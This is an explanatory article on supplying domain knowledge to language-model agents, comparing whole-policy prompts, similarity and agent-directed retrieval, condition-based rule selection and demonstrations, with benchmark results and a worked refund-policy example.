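# Giving domain knowledge to language-model agents: retrieval, demonstrations and summarised rules compared

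## What domain knowledge is and how an agent receives it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to continue the text it receives. An LLM agent is such a model running in a loop with other software, where it repeatedly reads its situation, chooses an action and sees the result. Companies use agents to answer customers, query databases and write code. Much of this work depends on domain knowledge, meaning the facts, definitions, rules and procedures of one particular setting, which the model's training often did not include. Plumb (2026), in *PayPal says its AI assistant went from 43% to 95% accuracy*, gives an example from the payments company. An agent asked about "new accounts" can fetch the right account records and still answer wrongly because it applies the wrong definition of "new".

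A company can supply domain knowledge in the prompt, the text the model reads before it responds. To compare the ways of doing this, suppose an online electronics shop runs an agent that handles refund requests under a forty-page returns policy. Page 4 allows a full refund on any item returned within 30 days of delivery. Page 31 makes an exception for refurbished items, which earn only store credit unless they arrived faulty, in which case the customer may choose a refund. A customer writes to request a refund for a $400 laptop.

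### One cycle of the agent

A language model only produces text, so it cannot look up an order or move money by itself. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes how tools make such actions possible. The model writes a tool call, the surrounding program executes it, and the result can go into the model's next prompt.

In the shop, the program assembles a prompt from the standing instructions (the agent's role, the tools and how to call them) and the customer's message. The model reads this and writes a call to the order-lookup tool. The program runs the lookup and adds the result to the prompt: one laptop, refurbished, delivered twelve days ago, $400. That completes one cycle of observing, deciding and acting. In the next cycle, the model might write a question to the customer about whether the laptop has a fault. She replies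 that it works but she has changed her mind. The model then writes a call to issue $400 in store credit, followed by a closing message. Weber calls this a reason-and-act loop. It runs until the model treats the task as complete.

This is how the conversation should go, but so far nothing has put page 31 in front of the model. Without it, a $400 refund to her card is the more likely ending. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, write a single step of an agent in a way that shows where the missing page could enter:

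$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid I, o_t, m_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $o_t$ is the current observation, $I$ is the standing instruction and $m_t$ is material the agent fetches from a store for this step. The model's weights, $\theta$, are the numbers set by training. The function $\pi_\theta$ assigns a probability to each possible action, and the sign $\sim$ means that the agent draws its action from those probabilities, so the same situation can lead to different actions on different runs. Training can put page 31 into $\theta$, the shop can write it into $I$ before any customer arrives, or the agent can fetch it as $m_t$ once the request comes in.

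### Weights and context

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once, and Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* compares it to working memory. The instructions, the conversation, the tool results and the model's replies all have to fit in it.

The shop's forty-page policy now fits easily in a model's context window. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so the policy is roughly 16,000 tokens. The page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the policy would fill about 1.5%. Cost is a better reason to want something shorter. The model rereads the whole prompt at every step, so a ten-step conversation involves 160,000 tokens of policy text. At the $10 per million input tokens listed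 for Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, that is $1.60 per customer, before any discount for text the provider caches. Including the full policy can also reduce accuracy, as the test results below indicate.

In-context learning is a model's use of material in its context. Usually the term refers to a prompt that contains an instruction and a few examples, from which the model picks up the pattern. Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey*, stress that this changes none of the model's parameters (its weights), so what the model learns doesn't carry over to the next conversation. This helps the shop, which can amend page 31 of its policy in the morning and have the agent apply the new version by the afternoon. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CL-bench*, use a separate term, context learning, for the harder job of acquiring new knowledge from a long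 and complicated text and then applying it, which is what a refund agent with a forty-page policy has to do.

Knowledge in the weights still supplies the English language, the idea of a refund and a general sense of how shops behave. It does not include a private policy, since, as Plaat and colleagues note, the model lacks information from special databases or from after the training date. It can also interfere with the use of supplied text. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, points to studies in which models often ignored the text they were given, since it can conflict with what they had learned in training. An exception like the one on page 31 seems especially exposed to this, because it departs from what most shops do. A company can also add the policy to the weights through further training, called fine-tuning,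 but must repeat the training whenever the knowledge changes, as *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) points out. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave models the same data through fine-tuning and in context, and found that the models generalised less flexibly from fine-tuning.

### Three forms of the same knowledge

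The simplest baseline is to paste the whole source into the agent's prompt. *What Makes a Sale?* (2026), a simulation of retail sales, does this with its customer-service agent. The prompt contains the policy on returns, refunds and exchanges, along with an instruction not to state any condition that isn't in the policy. With this method, nobody has to select the relevant parts in advance, but the model has to find them itself.

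Retrieved text is a passage, in its original wording, that a search procedure picks from the source for its relevance to the current input. Adding such passages to the prompt is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For the laptop, a good search would return the paragraph from page 31: "Refurbished items returned within 30 days of delivery receive store credit only. Where the item arrived faulty, the customer may choose a refund instead."

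A demonstration is a record of all or part of an earlier attempt at a task, included in the prompt as an example to follow. Luo and colleagues define the full record, a trajectory, as a chronological sequence of observations and actions. For a demonstration, the outcome also matters. In one demonstration the shop might use, a customer asked for a refund on refurbished headphones nine days after delivery. The agent looked up the order, asked whether the headphones worked, learned that they did, and issued $80 in store credit.

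Summarised rules are general statements that a language model has written after reading a longer source. From a shop's returns policy, the model might write "If an item is refurbished and not faulty, give store credit for returns within 30 days, never a refund." Forty rules of that length would take up less than a tenth of the tokens in the policy. The model might instead write "Refund all returns made within 30 days", which is shorter and correct for most of what the shop sells, but wrong for refurbished items that aren't faulty.

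These versions differ in how they convey the conditions under which the knowledge holds. In *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat conditions and known exceptions as part of any unit of knowledge, along with its content, and argue that nobody can safely reuse it elsewhere without them. They also distinguish experience, which is a record of what an agent tried and what followed, from knowledge, which is stated so that another agent can use it. The passage from page 31 states its conditions. The headphones case meets the same conditions but doesn't state them. The record shows that the headphones were refurbished, cost $80 and came back after nine days, but not which of these facts decided the outcome. The rule includes only the conditions its writer kept.

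Real policies make this harder than the invented one does. The airline policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test for customer-service agents, allows a certificate worth $100 per passenger after a cancelled flight, but only for customers who ask for compensation and who either have silver or gold status, have travel insurance or fly business class. A solved case in which a gold member travelling with one companion received $200 fits this policy, but it also fits a flat payment of $200. *MemEvoBench* (2026), which tests how an agent's stored memories can cause it to make mistakes, includes a similar error in its customer-service risks, where an agent remembers full refunds for lost parcels and extends them to customers who had signed for the goods. Its scenarios also include a bad rule, based on a claim from an online forum, under which an agent automatically declines certain refund requests from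 any account with a return rate above 15%.

The labels "retrieval", "demonstrations" and "rules" mix three separate questions: whether the prompt holds original or rewritten text, whether that text concerns a single case or a class of cases, and whether it is chosen before or after the task arrives.

| In the prompt | Wording | Scope | Time of choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole policy | original | general, with exceptions | before the task |
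| Retrieved passage | original | as in the source | after the task arrives |
| Demonstration | original record, sometimes trimmed | one case | either |
| Summarised rules | rewritten by a model | general | usually before |

Retrieval concerns only the last question, how to select knowledge, and the store it selects from can hold anything. In the scheme of Luo and colleagues, that store may contain raw trajectories, corrected versions of them, or rules abstracted from many of them. A shop could index a thousand solved cases and fetch the three nearest to the laptop request, or index four hundred rules and fetch the five that mention refurbished goods. Some demonstrations also include a small rule. *MemComposer* (2026), for example, shows transcripts of refund conversations with a review comment attached to the faulty turn, such as a comment that the agent should not have offered a certificate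 for a change of plan.

Any comparison of "RAG against rules" therefore needs to account for what else changed. If retrieved passages beat a fixed rule set, the reason may be that they keep the original wording, or that they were chosen after the customer wrote. Testing retrieval from the rules as well would help separate these explanations. A passage in its original wording can still be incomplete. Plumb reports that a question-answering tool in PayPal's personnel department struggled with procedures until the team stored their ordered steps together instead of in separate chunks. Similarly, splitting page 31 between its two sentences would separate "store credit only" from the clause on faulty goods.

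### Testing whether the knowledge helps

The basic experiment keeps the agent and the tasks fixed and changes only the knowledge in the prompt. An automatic check determines whether each task succeeded, and the share of successes is the pass rate. For the refund agent, the check would confirm that the shop's records after the conversation show $400 in store credit, no payment to the card and no other changes. The test requests must differ from the solved cases in the prompt, or the agent could pass by copying.

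The run without any added knowledge is important because it shows how many requests the agent can pass without the rules. Suppose the shop tests 100 requests, of which 90 concern ordinary items and ten concern refurbished ones in working order. An agent that has never seen the policy but assumes a standard 30-day refund could pass all 90, and so could an agent whose rule set omits the exception. Both would score 90%, so the rules would have contributed nothing. Only the ten requests about refurbished items can show whether a rule set is useful.

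Dou and colleagues built CL-bench to rule out such lucky guesses. Experts wrote 500 contexts containing invented, altered or very obscure knowledge, such as the legal system of a fictional country, and 1,899 tasks that depend on it. Without the context, the success rate was below 1%. With the context in the prompt, the best of ten models, GPT-5.1, still solved only 23.7% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 ignored something in the context in 55.3% of its failures and misapplied something in 61.5% (one answer can do both). These tests have models answer questions without tools, so an agent has further ways to fail.

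In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) tested agents that serve the customers of a fictional bank, whose knowledge fills 698 documents, or about 195,000 tokens. They compared four conditions: no access to the documents, all of them pasted in, search, and only the documents that each task required, as checked by two independent reviewers. With no access, the pass rate averaged about 2%, which the researchers attribute to two of the 97 tasks, both of which test whether the agent invents answers when information is absent. GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting passed about 12% of tasks with all the documents pasted in, 23% to 26% with the various search methods, and 33% with only the required documents. Gemini 3 Pro passed only slightly more tasks with search (13% to 16%) than with everything pasted in (about 12%), but it also reached 33% with only the required documents.

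Pasting in the whole source sometimes works nearly as well as more elaborate methods. On CL-bench, where contexts average about 10,000 tokens, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) tested twelve such methods and found limited gains over giving the model the full context. The two benchmarks differ in many ways, but length is an obvious possible explanation for the different results, and Dou and colleagues found that success fell as inputs grew longer. At 16,000 tokens, the shop's policy is much closer in length to a CL-bench context than to the bank's archive. Anyone proposing to summarise the policy should first show that an agent performs better with the summary than with the full text.

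The checked documents in *τ-Knowledge* set an upper bound on what better searching could achieve. For rule sets, the equivalent is a list written by an expert who knows the policy and makes sure the rules cover every test request. This condition helps to locate the cause of a failure. Suppose the agent handles five of the ten refurbished items correctly with model-written rules and nine with the expert's. Both are rule sets, so the form cannot explain the gap, and the fault lies in how the model wrote its rules. If the agent also manages only five with the expert's rules, the next step is to give it the same content as a passage or as solved cases. If its score then rose to nine, rules were the wrong form for this agent. If its score did not rise, that would suggest the agent cannot use the knowledge in any form.

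Such a bound applies only to the model tested and goes out of date as newer models replace it. Claude Opus 4.5 achieved the best result that Shi and colleagues obtained with the checked documents, 39.7%. Qwen3.8 Max now leads Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which comes from the same framework, with 51.3%. Details of the two set-ups may differ, but a bound from early 2026 is clearly a poor guide to what current agents can do with the same kind of documents.

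Companies run looser versions of the with-and-without test on their own systems. According to Plumb, the accuracy of PayPal's assistant on internal questions rose from 43% to 95% after PayPal gave the assistant its standard queries and written procedures for analysing data, without changing the model. The figures are PayPal's own. Ren Zhang, who heads AI product at PayPal, warned that a test set can leave out the questions users ask most often, in which case its score misrepresents their experience.

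An agent that samples its actions may also pass a task once and fail it the next time. Guy (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured this on 507 business tasks with written policies. Claude Opus 5 passed 66.5% of tasks on a single attempt, but only 47.5% on all twenty attempts. A refund agent that applies page 31 on most days would score fairly well on single attempts and still pay refunds the shop does not owe.

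## Retrieval: selecting the passage or rule that applies

An agent with the whole returns policy in its prompt has to find the relevant rule on page 31 itself. With retrieval, a search selects a few passages from the policy, and the agent sees only those. Whether the laptop customer gets the right answer then depends heavily on what counts as a match in the search.

### Retrieval by similarity

In the form of RAG common today, as Weber describes it, a program extracts the source's text in advance, splits it into chunks and runs each chunk through an embedding model, a neural network that turns text into a list of numbers called a vector. When a request arrives, the same model turns the request into a vector, and the program puts the chunks with the most similar vectors into the prompt. The language model only writes a response from the material it receives and takes no part in the search.

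Programs usually measure similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

$$\mathrm{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies their lengths. Sun, Xu and Li (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, write the whole procedure as

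$$C_{\mathrm{RAG}}(x) = \underset{c_i \in D}{\mathrm{Top}\text{-}k}\ \ \mathrm{sim}(\mathrm{emb}(x), \mathrm{emb}(c_i))$$

where $x$ is the input, the $c_i$ are the chunks of document $D$, and $\mathrm{emb}$ is the embedding model. The designer chooses $k$, the number of chunks to insert.

Vectors used in practice have hundreds or thousands of numbers with no readable meaning. Suppose instead that a vector has only three numbers, which stand loosely for refunds, laptops and the condition of the goods.

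| Chunk of the policy | Vector | Similarity to "refund for my laptop" (3, 2, 0) | Similarity to "refund for a refurbished laptop" (3, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page 4: refunds within 30 days | (3, 0, 0) | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Page 12: packing a laptop for return | (1, 3, 0) | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Page 31: refurbished items | (2, 0, 3) | 0.46 | 0.81 |

For page 31 and the shorter request, the products add up to 3×2 + 2×0 + 0×3 = 6. Both vectors have length √13, so the similarity is 6/13, or 0.46. With $k = 2$ the prompt includes pages 4 and 12, so the agent sees a page that grants the refund but none that limits it. Keyword search would probably fail too. The standard method, BM25, scores a chunk by the words it shares with the request and gives rare words more weight, but this customer never wrote "refurbished".

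### Search directed by the agent

In the last column of the table, page 31 moves to first place after the agent looks up the order and adds what it learned to the query. A system that searches once, using the customer's own message, never gets this ranking. In agentic RAG, search is a tool that the agent can call like any other, and *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the change as giving the agent control over when, what and how to retrieve.

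This makes the result depend on how well the model searches. In the bank tests by Shi and colleagues, each embedding or keyword search returned ten documents, but the average task required 18.6, so agents usually had to search several times. With the same embedding model, Claude Opus 4.5 brought 57% of the required documents into its context, while GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off brought in 28%. The researchers attributed about 23% of failures to inefficient searching and unwarranted assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed she meant credit cards and never looked at the other accounts.

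An agent can also search without vectors. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents the raw files and ordinary terminal commands such as grep, which lists the lines of a file that contain a given string. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of research questions that take many searches, Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 69.0% to 80.0% when terminal commands replaced an embedding-based search tool, and the cost of the whole run fell from $1,440 to $1,016. With the terminal, agents could check exact phrases, read around a match and follow a name into the next search. Finding more of the relevant documents was not the main source of the gain, since agents often found those with either method.

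Other comparisons are less clear. In the bank tests, terminal search averaged 19.2% across models, against about 17% for embeddings or keywords, but GPT-5.2 without reasoning gained nothing from it. Terminal agents also issued 28.8 commands per task and added 6.6 seconds to the median turn, a delay customers would notice. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and Lumer, 2026) compared grep with vector search on 116 questions about long conversation histories. Grep was generally more accurate, but scores depended strongly on the software around the model. *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026) tested four very different code-search tools with the same model. Their exact-match scores were within about 0.04 of each other, too close to separate on samples of 30 and 96 queries. In these tests, the agent's success depended on which file the model chose, regardless of how it had found the candidates.

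According to Artificial Analysis, the best current models pass about twice as many of the bank tasks, so early-2026 comparisons of search tools may not hold for them.

### The most similar passage and the rule that applies

Better queries help when the agent knows which fact matters. For rules this is often the thing it does not know. Sun and colleagues call the problem retrieval objective mismatch: the search ranks text by its resemblance to the input, while the task depends on whether a rule's condition holds. Their example is a Wikipedia sentence that describes Hamas as a "militant organization". Similarity search returned a passage about describing political movements. The rule that applied was about stating disputed characterisations in Wikipedia's own voice, and it had little wording in common with the sentence. What the editor needs, in their notation, is

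$$\mathcal{R}^{\star}(x; D) = \{\, r \in \mathcal{R}(D) \mid \mathrm{cond}(r)\ \text{holds for}\ x \,\}$$

that is, every rule $r$ in the document whose condition the input satisfies. No $k$ appears in this definition, since one input may trigger no rules and another thirty.

Raising $k$ retrieves more of the rules that apply, but the number of irrelevant rules grows faster. *Beyond Retrieval Relevance* (2026) measured this for driving, where a system must find the rules that identify a risk in the current scene. When one system retrieved sixteen rules instead of five, the share of needed rules it found rose from 18% to 66%, but the share of its retrieved rules that applied to the scene fell from 11% to 8%. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) tested retrieval from sets of up to 1,000 rules. It attributes the limits of embedding, keyword and combined search to semantic mismatch, and reports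 that errors compound when a problem needs several rounds of retrieval.

### Testing each rule's condition

Sun and colleagues' alternative, Task-Aligned Retrieval (TAG), first has a language model rewrite the document as condition-action rules. This takes five phases:

1. The model copies out, word for word, the passages that require, forbid, recommend or permit something, and leaves the background behind.
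2. It splits them into units with one condition and one action each. The prompt tells it to keep an exception with the rule it qualifies, which is what page 31 would need.
3. It turns each unit into a condition that someone can check against the input and an action that someone can carry out. "The text is biased" is too vague to check. Whether a sentence states an evaluation in the author's voice without attribution can be checked.
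4. It compares rules on related subjects, merges duplicates and flags conflicts.
5. An ordinary program checks that each rule's quoted source really occurs in the document, allowing for small differences, and discards the rule if not. Passages that no rule covers go back to phase 3.

The remaining steps run once per input. A matcher model receives the input and the condition of a single rule, and answers yes or no to whether the input satisfies it. Doubtful cases count as no. The matcher does not receive the rule's action, because an attractive action might lead it to accept a rule that does not apply. The acting model then receives the actions of all matched rules, without their conditions.

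That last choice could cause trouble in the shop. A working refurbished laptop returned after twelve days meets both conditions, "returned within 30 days" and "refurbished and not faulty". The acting model would receive one instruction to refund in full and another to give store credit only, with nothing to show which is the exception. To prevent this, the rule writer would have to include the exception in the condition of the general rule.

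The method also needs one model call per rule for every new input. *RIMRULE* (2026) describes a less compute-intensive compromise for agents that use tools. It drops the tool-use rules whose scope does not match the available tools, then ranks the rest by the similarity of structured fields instead of free text.

### Results on three tasks

The three tasks differ in how closely the inputs resemble the rules. In the first, a model rewrote 107 sentences that Wikipedia editors had flagged as breaking the site's neutrality policy, a text of about 15,000 words. In the second, it completed 164 short Python functions in line with PEP 8, the language's style guide, and a program called Pylint scored the style on a scale that runs up to 10. The third asked whether proposed transactions broke the contract rules of the NBA, the American basketball league. With DeepSeek-V4 as both matcher and acting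 model, the results were:

| Knowledge in the prompt | Neutrality violations fixed | Pylint score | NBA problems correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 9.12 | 42.9% |
| Standard RAG, best of four values of k | 60.8% | 9.21 | 43.6% |
| All extracted rules | 63.5% | 9.32 | 39.7% |
| Applicable rules only | 68.2% | 9.36 | 44.2% |

Most of the improvement on the Wikipedia task came from having any of the policy in the prompt. Selecting the applicable rules, 21 on average, fixed 73 of the 107 sentences, compared with 68 for all the rules together and 65 for the best standard RAG. The paper reports 119 rules in the finished set but 131 in the all-rules prompt, so selection and the all-rules prompt may have drawn on slightly different sets.

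A language model judged the rewrites. Two human raters also scored the first 40 cases, without knowing which method had produced which rewrite. They were more lenient than the model but ranked the methods in the same order: 92.4% fixed with applicable rules, 85.0% with all rules and 65.0% with standard RAG. The advantage of applicable rules was statistically significant over standard RAG but not over all rules. Rewrites made with applicable rules scored lower for keeping the original facts, at 4.13 on the model judge's five-point scale, compared with 4.44 for those made with twenty retrieved chunks.

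None of the conditions gave the model the full neutrality policy in its original wording, although its 15,000 words would fit easily in a current context window. The study therefore supports using extracted rules over retrieved fragments, but it cannot show whether the rules left out something useful from the full text.

The methods perform almost equally well on the Python task. According to Sun and colleagues, this is because the style rules concern things visible in the code, such as imports and line breaks, so a similarity search already finds most of the rules that apply.

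### Separating the unit from the criterion

TAG changes two things about standard RAG at once. It retrieves rules instead of chunks, and it selects them by their conditions instead of by similarity. Sun and colleagues ran all four combinations on the Wikipedia task, using a smaller model, Qwen3-30B:

| Retrieved unit | Selected by similarity | Selected by condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks of 500 characters | 53.3% | 59.8% |
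| Extracted rules | 54.2% | 64.5% |

Rewriting the policy as rules added only 0.9 points when retrieval was by similarity. Selecting by testing conditions added 6.5 points with raw chunks and 10.3 with rules. Rules and condition tests seem to reinforce each other, probably because an extracted rule gives the matcher an explicit condition to test.

The 10.3-point gap probably overstates the benefit of precise selection. Selection by condition gave the model 32.6 rules on average, while selection by similarity gave it only 21. When the same model received every rule, it fixed 62.6% of the violations, just two sentences fewer than when it received only the applicable rules. So most of the gap may come from similarity search leaving out needed rules, and little from sparing the model rules that did not apply.

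In a further control, run with DeepSeek-V4, the matcher judged whether each rule was relevant instead of whether its condition held. The fix rate dropped from 68.2% to 63.6%, about the same as with all the rules. This suggests that the wording of the question matters, but the control prompt also included each rule's action, so the wording was not the only change.

The way the rules were written also mattered. When Sun and colleagues left out phase 3, which makes conditions checkable and actions concrete, the Wikipedia fix rate fell to 63.6%. On the NBA problems, tested with Qwen3-30B, accuracy fell from 35.9% to 29.2%, slightly below the 30.1% the model reached with no rules. The matcher also accepted 34 NBA rules per problem instead of 14, because a condition like "when the contract is sufficiently large" excludes very little. Leaving out any one of the other phases lowered the scores by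 2.8 to 3.7 points on Wikipedia and 1.5 to 5.7 points on the NBA problems. The samples are too small to rank those phases reliably, but leaving out phase 3 caused the largest drop on both tasks.

### Several rules at once

The NBA problems come from *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that also covers airline baggage fees and income tax. Annotators who knew the league's rules wrote proposed signings and trades and recorded which rules each one involved. Many of the rules are similar. For instance, several exceptions let a team exceed the salary cap, each with its own limits. Zhou and colleagues put the reference rules in the prompt, so nothing had to be retrieved. The strongest model they tested, o1-preview, still applied only about half of the relevant rules on the easiest NBA problems. Models have improved greatly since then, but the result shows that a model can fail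 to apply a rule even when the rule is in its prompt.

Sun and colleagues used 156 of these problems, with 195 rules extracted from a 60,000-word labour agreement. An answer counted only if it was right about whether there was a violation, which transaction caused it and which team was responsible. Their best result was 69 correct answers (44.2%), compared with 67 for the model with no rules.

That near-tie combines opposite effects. On the 61 problems with a single transaction, the applicable rules raised the number correct from 33 to 40. On the 69 problems with two interacting transactions, they lowered it from 30 to 25. On the 26 problems with three or more, the number correct stayed at four, while standard RAG with ten chunks solved six. The researchers conclude that better retrieval helps when the difficulty is finding the governing rule, but does not solve the separate problem of combining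 several rules.

Retrieval may still be part of the problem. A matcher that finds each needed rule 90% of the time, independently, finds all four rules for a complicated trade only about 66% of the time. The prompt also instructs the acting model to answer "legal" when its material does not establish a violation, so missing a single rule can lead it to call an illegal trade legal. The same instruction may help explain the high score without any rules, since the answer for a legal trade does not have to name a transaction or team.

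Interacting rules cause failures in customer service too. Shi and colleagues describe a customer who wants to dispute a transaction and raise her credit limit. The bank's policy is to reject any increase while a dispute is pending, so the outcome depends on which request is handled first. Many agents handled the requests in the order she made them.

### Retrieval within and among skill documents

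Much of the 2026 work on retrieval concerns skills, which are packaged sets of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a kind of task. A skill document can run to thousands of tokens, so an agent may need only part of it. Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SkillPager*, had a model split each document into pieces and label them as steps, examples, parameters, preconditions, error handling or concepts. For each request, their system then picks pieces one at a time, always taking the piece $n$ with the highest value of

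$$\mathrm{MMR}(n) = \lambda\, \mathrm{sim}(q, n) - (1 - \lambda) \max_{s \in S} \mathrm{sim}(s, n)$$

where $q$ is the request, $S$ is the set of pieces already chosen and $\lambda$ is 0.7. The formula rewards resemblance to the request and penalises repetition of what the set already contains.

A language model judged the selected pieces sufficient for the task in 78.9% of 1,975 requests over 395 skills, compared with 82.2% for the full document, and the prompts were 47% shorter. The same formula applied to plain fixed-length chunks reached 81.8% but used 29% more tokens. The labelled pieces therefore saved money without improving the content. The scores don't measure how often an agent completes the task or show what material was missing. If the omitted pieces were mostly exceptions, the shorter prompts would not be worth it to the shop, even for a three-point drop in sufficiency.

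Finding the right skill in a large library is harder. Kang, Cho and Kim (2026), in *SkillRet*, collected 16,129 public skills and tested retrieval with 4,392 model-written requests over a held-out pool of 6,006 skills. They scored each method by NDCG@10, which is 100 when the needed skills are at the top of the first ten results and falls when they rank lower or are missing. The best general-purpose embedding model scored 70.3, and the best earlier model built for skills scored 73.5. An embedding model they trained on their own data scored 86.4.

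Requests that need several skills remain difficult. One general-purpose model placed the right skill in its top ten for 83.8% of requests that needed one skill, but found all three for only 1.8% of requests that needed three. Training a model of the same size on skill data raised the second figure to 42.1%.

Better search did not make agents more successful in the one end-to-end test that Kang and colleagues ran. On 80 Terminal-Bench tasks, which involve practical work at a computer's command line, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 65.5% without retrieved skills and 65.8% with them, while the average cost per attempt fell from $0.86 to $0.78. A skill can match a request well but contain only what the agent could work out alone.

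Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CompSkill*, select skills by how well they worked before. Their agents attempted practice tasks with two different guides each. Because success on an easy task says little about a guide, the method learns only from tasks where one guide led to success and the other to failure. Suppose guide $a$ has usefulness $u_a$, task $i$ has difficulty $\delta_i$, and the odds of success are $e^{u_a - \delta_i}$. When exactly one of guides $a$ and $b$ succeeds, the odds that it was $a$ are

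$$\frac{e^{u_a - \delta_i}}{e^{u_b - \delta_i}} = e^{u_a - u_b}$$

and the difficulty of the task cancels out. The system uses these comparisons to adjust the ranking of the guides. The agent still receives an original guide and never sees the past runs, unlike an agent that retrieves past trajectories as demonstrations.

One of their cases closely resembles the problem of page 31. A user asks what proportion of Airbnb listings in one neighbourhood have a flexible cancellation policy. Similarity search retrieves a guide to looking up single records in the Airbnb database, and the agent fails. The guide to counting over many listings is not among the ten most similar. The system adds the counting guide because it had worked on similar practice tasks where the lookup guide failed, and the agent then answers correctly.

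On 332 such database questions, GPT-5.6-luna answered 197 correctly with no guide, 235 with the most similar guide and 256 with the guide that CompSkill chose. The strongest competing method, which uses a language model to reorder the candidate guides, reached 249, and the gap between it and CompSkill could be due to chance. On 332 new questions built from the same templates, the gap was wider, at 256 to 245, and statistically significant.

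Shen and colleagues also found that replacing the correct guide with one for a different operation on the same database lowered the agent's success rate by 17 to 25 percentage points, while replacing it with an unrelated document lowered it by 8 to 16. Even when the agent had the correct guide, adding one for the wrong operation did more harm than adding one for another database, with 67 of 96 tasks completed compared with 75. Similarity search is especially likely to retrieve a guide for the wrong operation, because guides for the same database describe the same data in much the same words.

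Learning from outcomes requires practice tasks that produce a usable contrast between guides. For the database questions, Shen and colleagues ran 318 practice tasks with two guides each, and only 72 produced such a contrast for the GPT models. On two other benchmarks, where practice produced eight contrasts or fewer, the method did no better than the strongest alternatives. A shop whose agent already handles most returns correctly would collect contrasts slowly, and would need them most for rare cases like the refurbished laptop.

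## Demonstrations: showing the agent completed tasks

CompSkill uses past runs only to rank written guides, but the runs themselves can also go into the prompt as demonstrations.

### What a demonstration contains

A question-and-answer example pairs a request with its result. In the refurbished headphones case, these are the customer's message and the answer, $80 in store credit. A demonstration also includes the steps in between, so the agent can learn which tool to call first, how to write the call and when to stop.

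Many demonstrations also include reasoning. Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents*, write a trajectory as

$$\tau = \langle r_1, a_1, o_1, \ldots, r_T, a_T, o_T \rangle$$

where $r_t$ is a thought (a short text about the agent's progress), $a_t$ is the action and $o_t$ is the observation that followed. In the headphones case, one thought might be "This item is refurbished, so I need to know whether it works." Without that line, the record shows that the agent asked about faults but not why. Records of human work usually lack thoughts, so Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *TRAD*, had a language model add them afterwards, with the correct action in view. A thought of that kind is a plausible reason for the action, which may differ from the person's real one.

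The shop also has to decide which demonstrations to show. It can use the same demonstration for every customer or search for one for each request. The prompt can include a whole trajectory or only one or two steps, and it can include failures as well as successes. *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) compares prompts containing only high-quality trajectories with prompts that mix good and poor ones, each with its quality score. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026), successes show workable strategies, while failures show invalid assumptions and chances to recover. A run in which the agent wrongly paid $80 to the customer's card could therefore be useful, but it would need a clear label because the agent might otherwise copy the mistake.

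### Selecting whole trajectories

Gupta and colleagues tested demonstrations on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate nine simulated apps through 457 functions. One task is to request $13 from a friend on the payment app Venmo, with a given note. The agent passes only if automatic checks find every required change and no others.

AppWorld does not provide solutions as agent trajectories, so the researchers used GPT-4o to generate them. GPT-4o attempted 147 practice tasks, and a checker kept the successful runs. These runs then served as demonstrations when GPT-4o retried the tasks it had failed. It eventually solved 141 of the 147 tasks without any hand-written solutions.

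For each test task, a program chose demonstrations by comparing task descriptions. Ranking the candidates one by one can produce near-duplicates. Suppose a customer wants to return a laptop and also change the delivery address on another order. The two highest-ranked demonstrations might both be refunds, leaving the agent with no example of an address change. Set selection avoids this by scoring the demonstrations together. In simplified form, the score of a set $Z$ for a request $x$ is

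$$\mathrm{score}(x, Z) = \frac{1}{|x|} \sum_{w \in x} \ \max_{z \in Z} \ \max_{v \in z} \ \mathrm{sim}(w, v)$$

For each token $w$ in the request, the formula finds the closest matching token $v$ anywhere in the set of demonstrations, then averages the match scores over the request. A second refund demonstration adds almost nothing to the score because the first already matches the words about refunds, while a demonstration of an address change matches the remaining words.

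On 168 test tasks, GPT-4o's results were:

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Tasks solved | Reliability | Robustness | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 22.0% | 15.2% | 21.9 |
| One fixed, handwritten | 50.6% | 40.5% | 30.4% | 14.6 |
| One at random from the pool | 58.9% | 43.5% | 37.5% | 14.8 |
| The most similar one | 64.0% | 57.1% | 44.6% | 13.4 |
| Two, ranked separately | 64.9% | 59.5% | 50.0% | 12.2 |
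| Two, selected as a set | 65.8% | 61.3% | 53.6% | 11.5 |

Compared with the fixed demonstration, two trajectories selected as a set raised reliability, the share of tasks that the agent solved on repeated runs, by 20.8 points. They also raised robustness, the share of scenarios in which the agent solved all three variants of a task, by 23.2 points.

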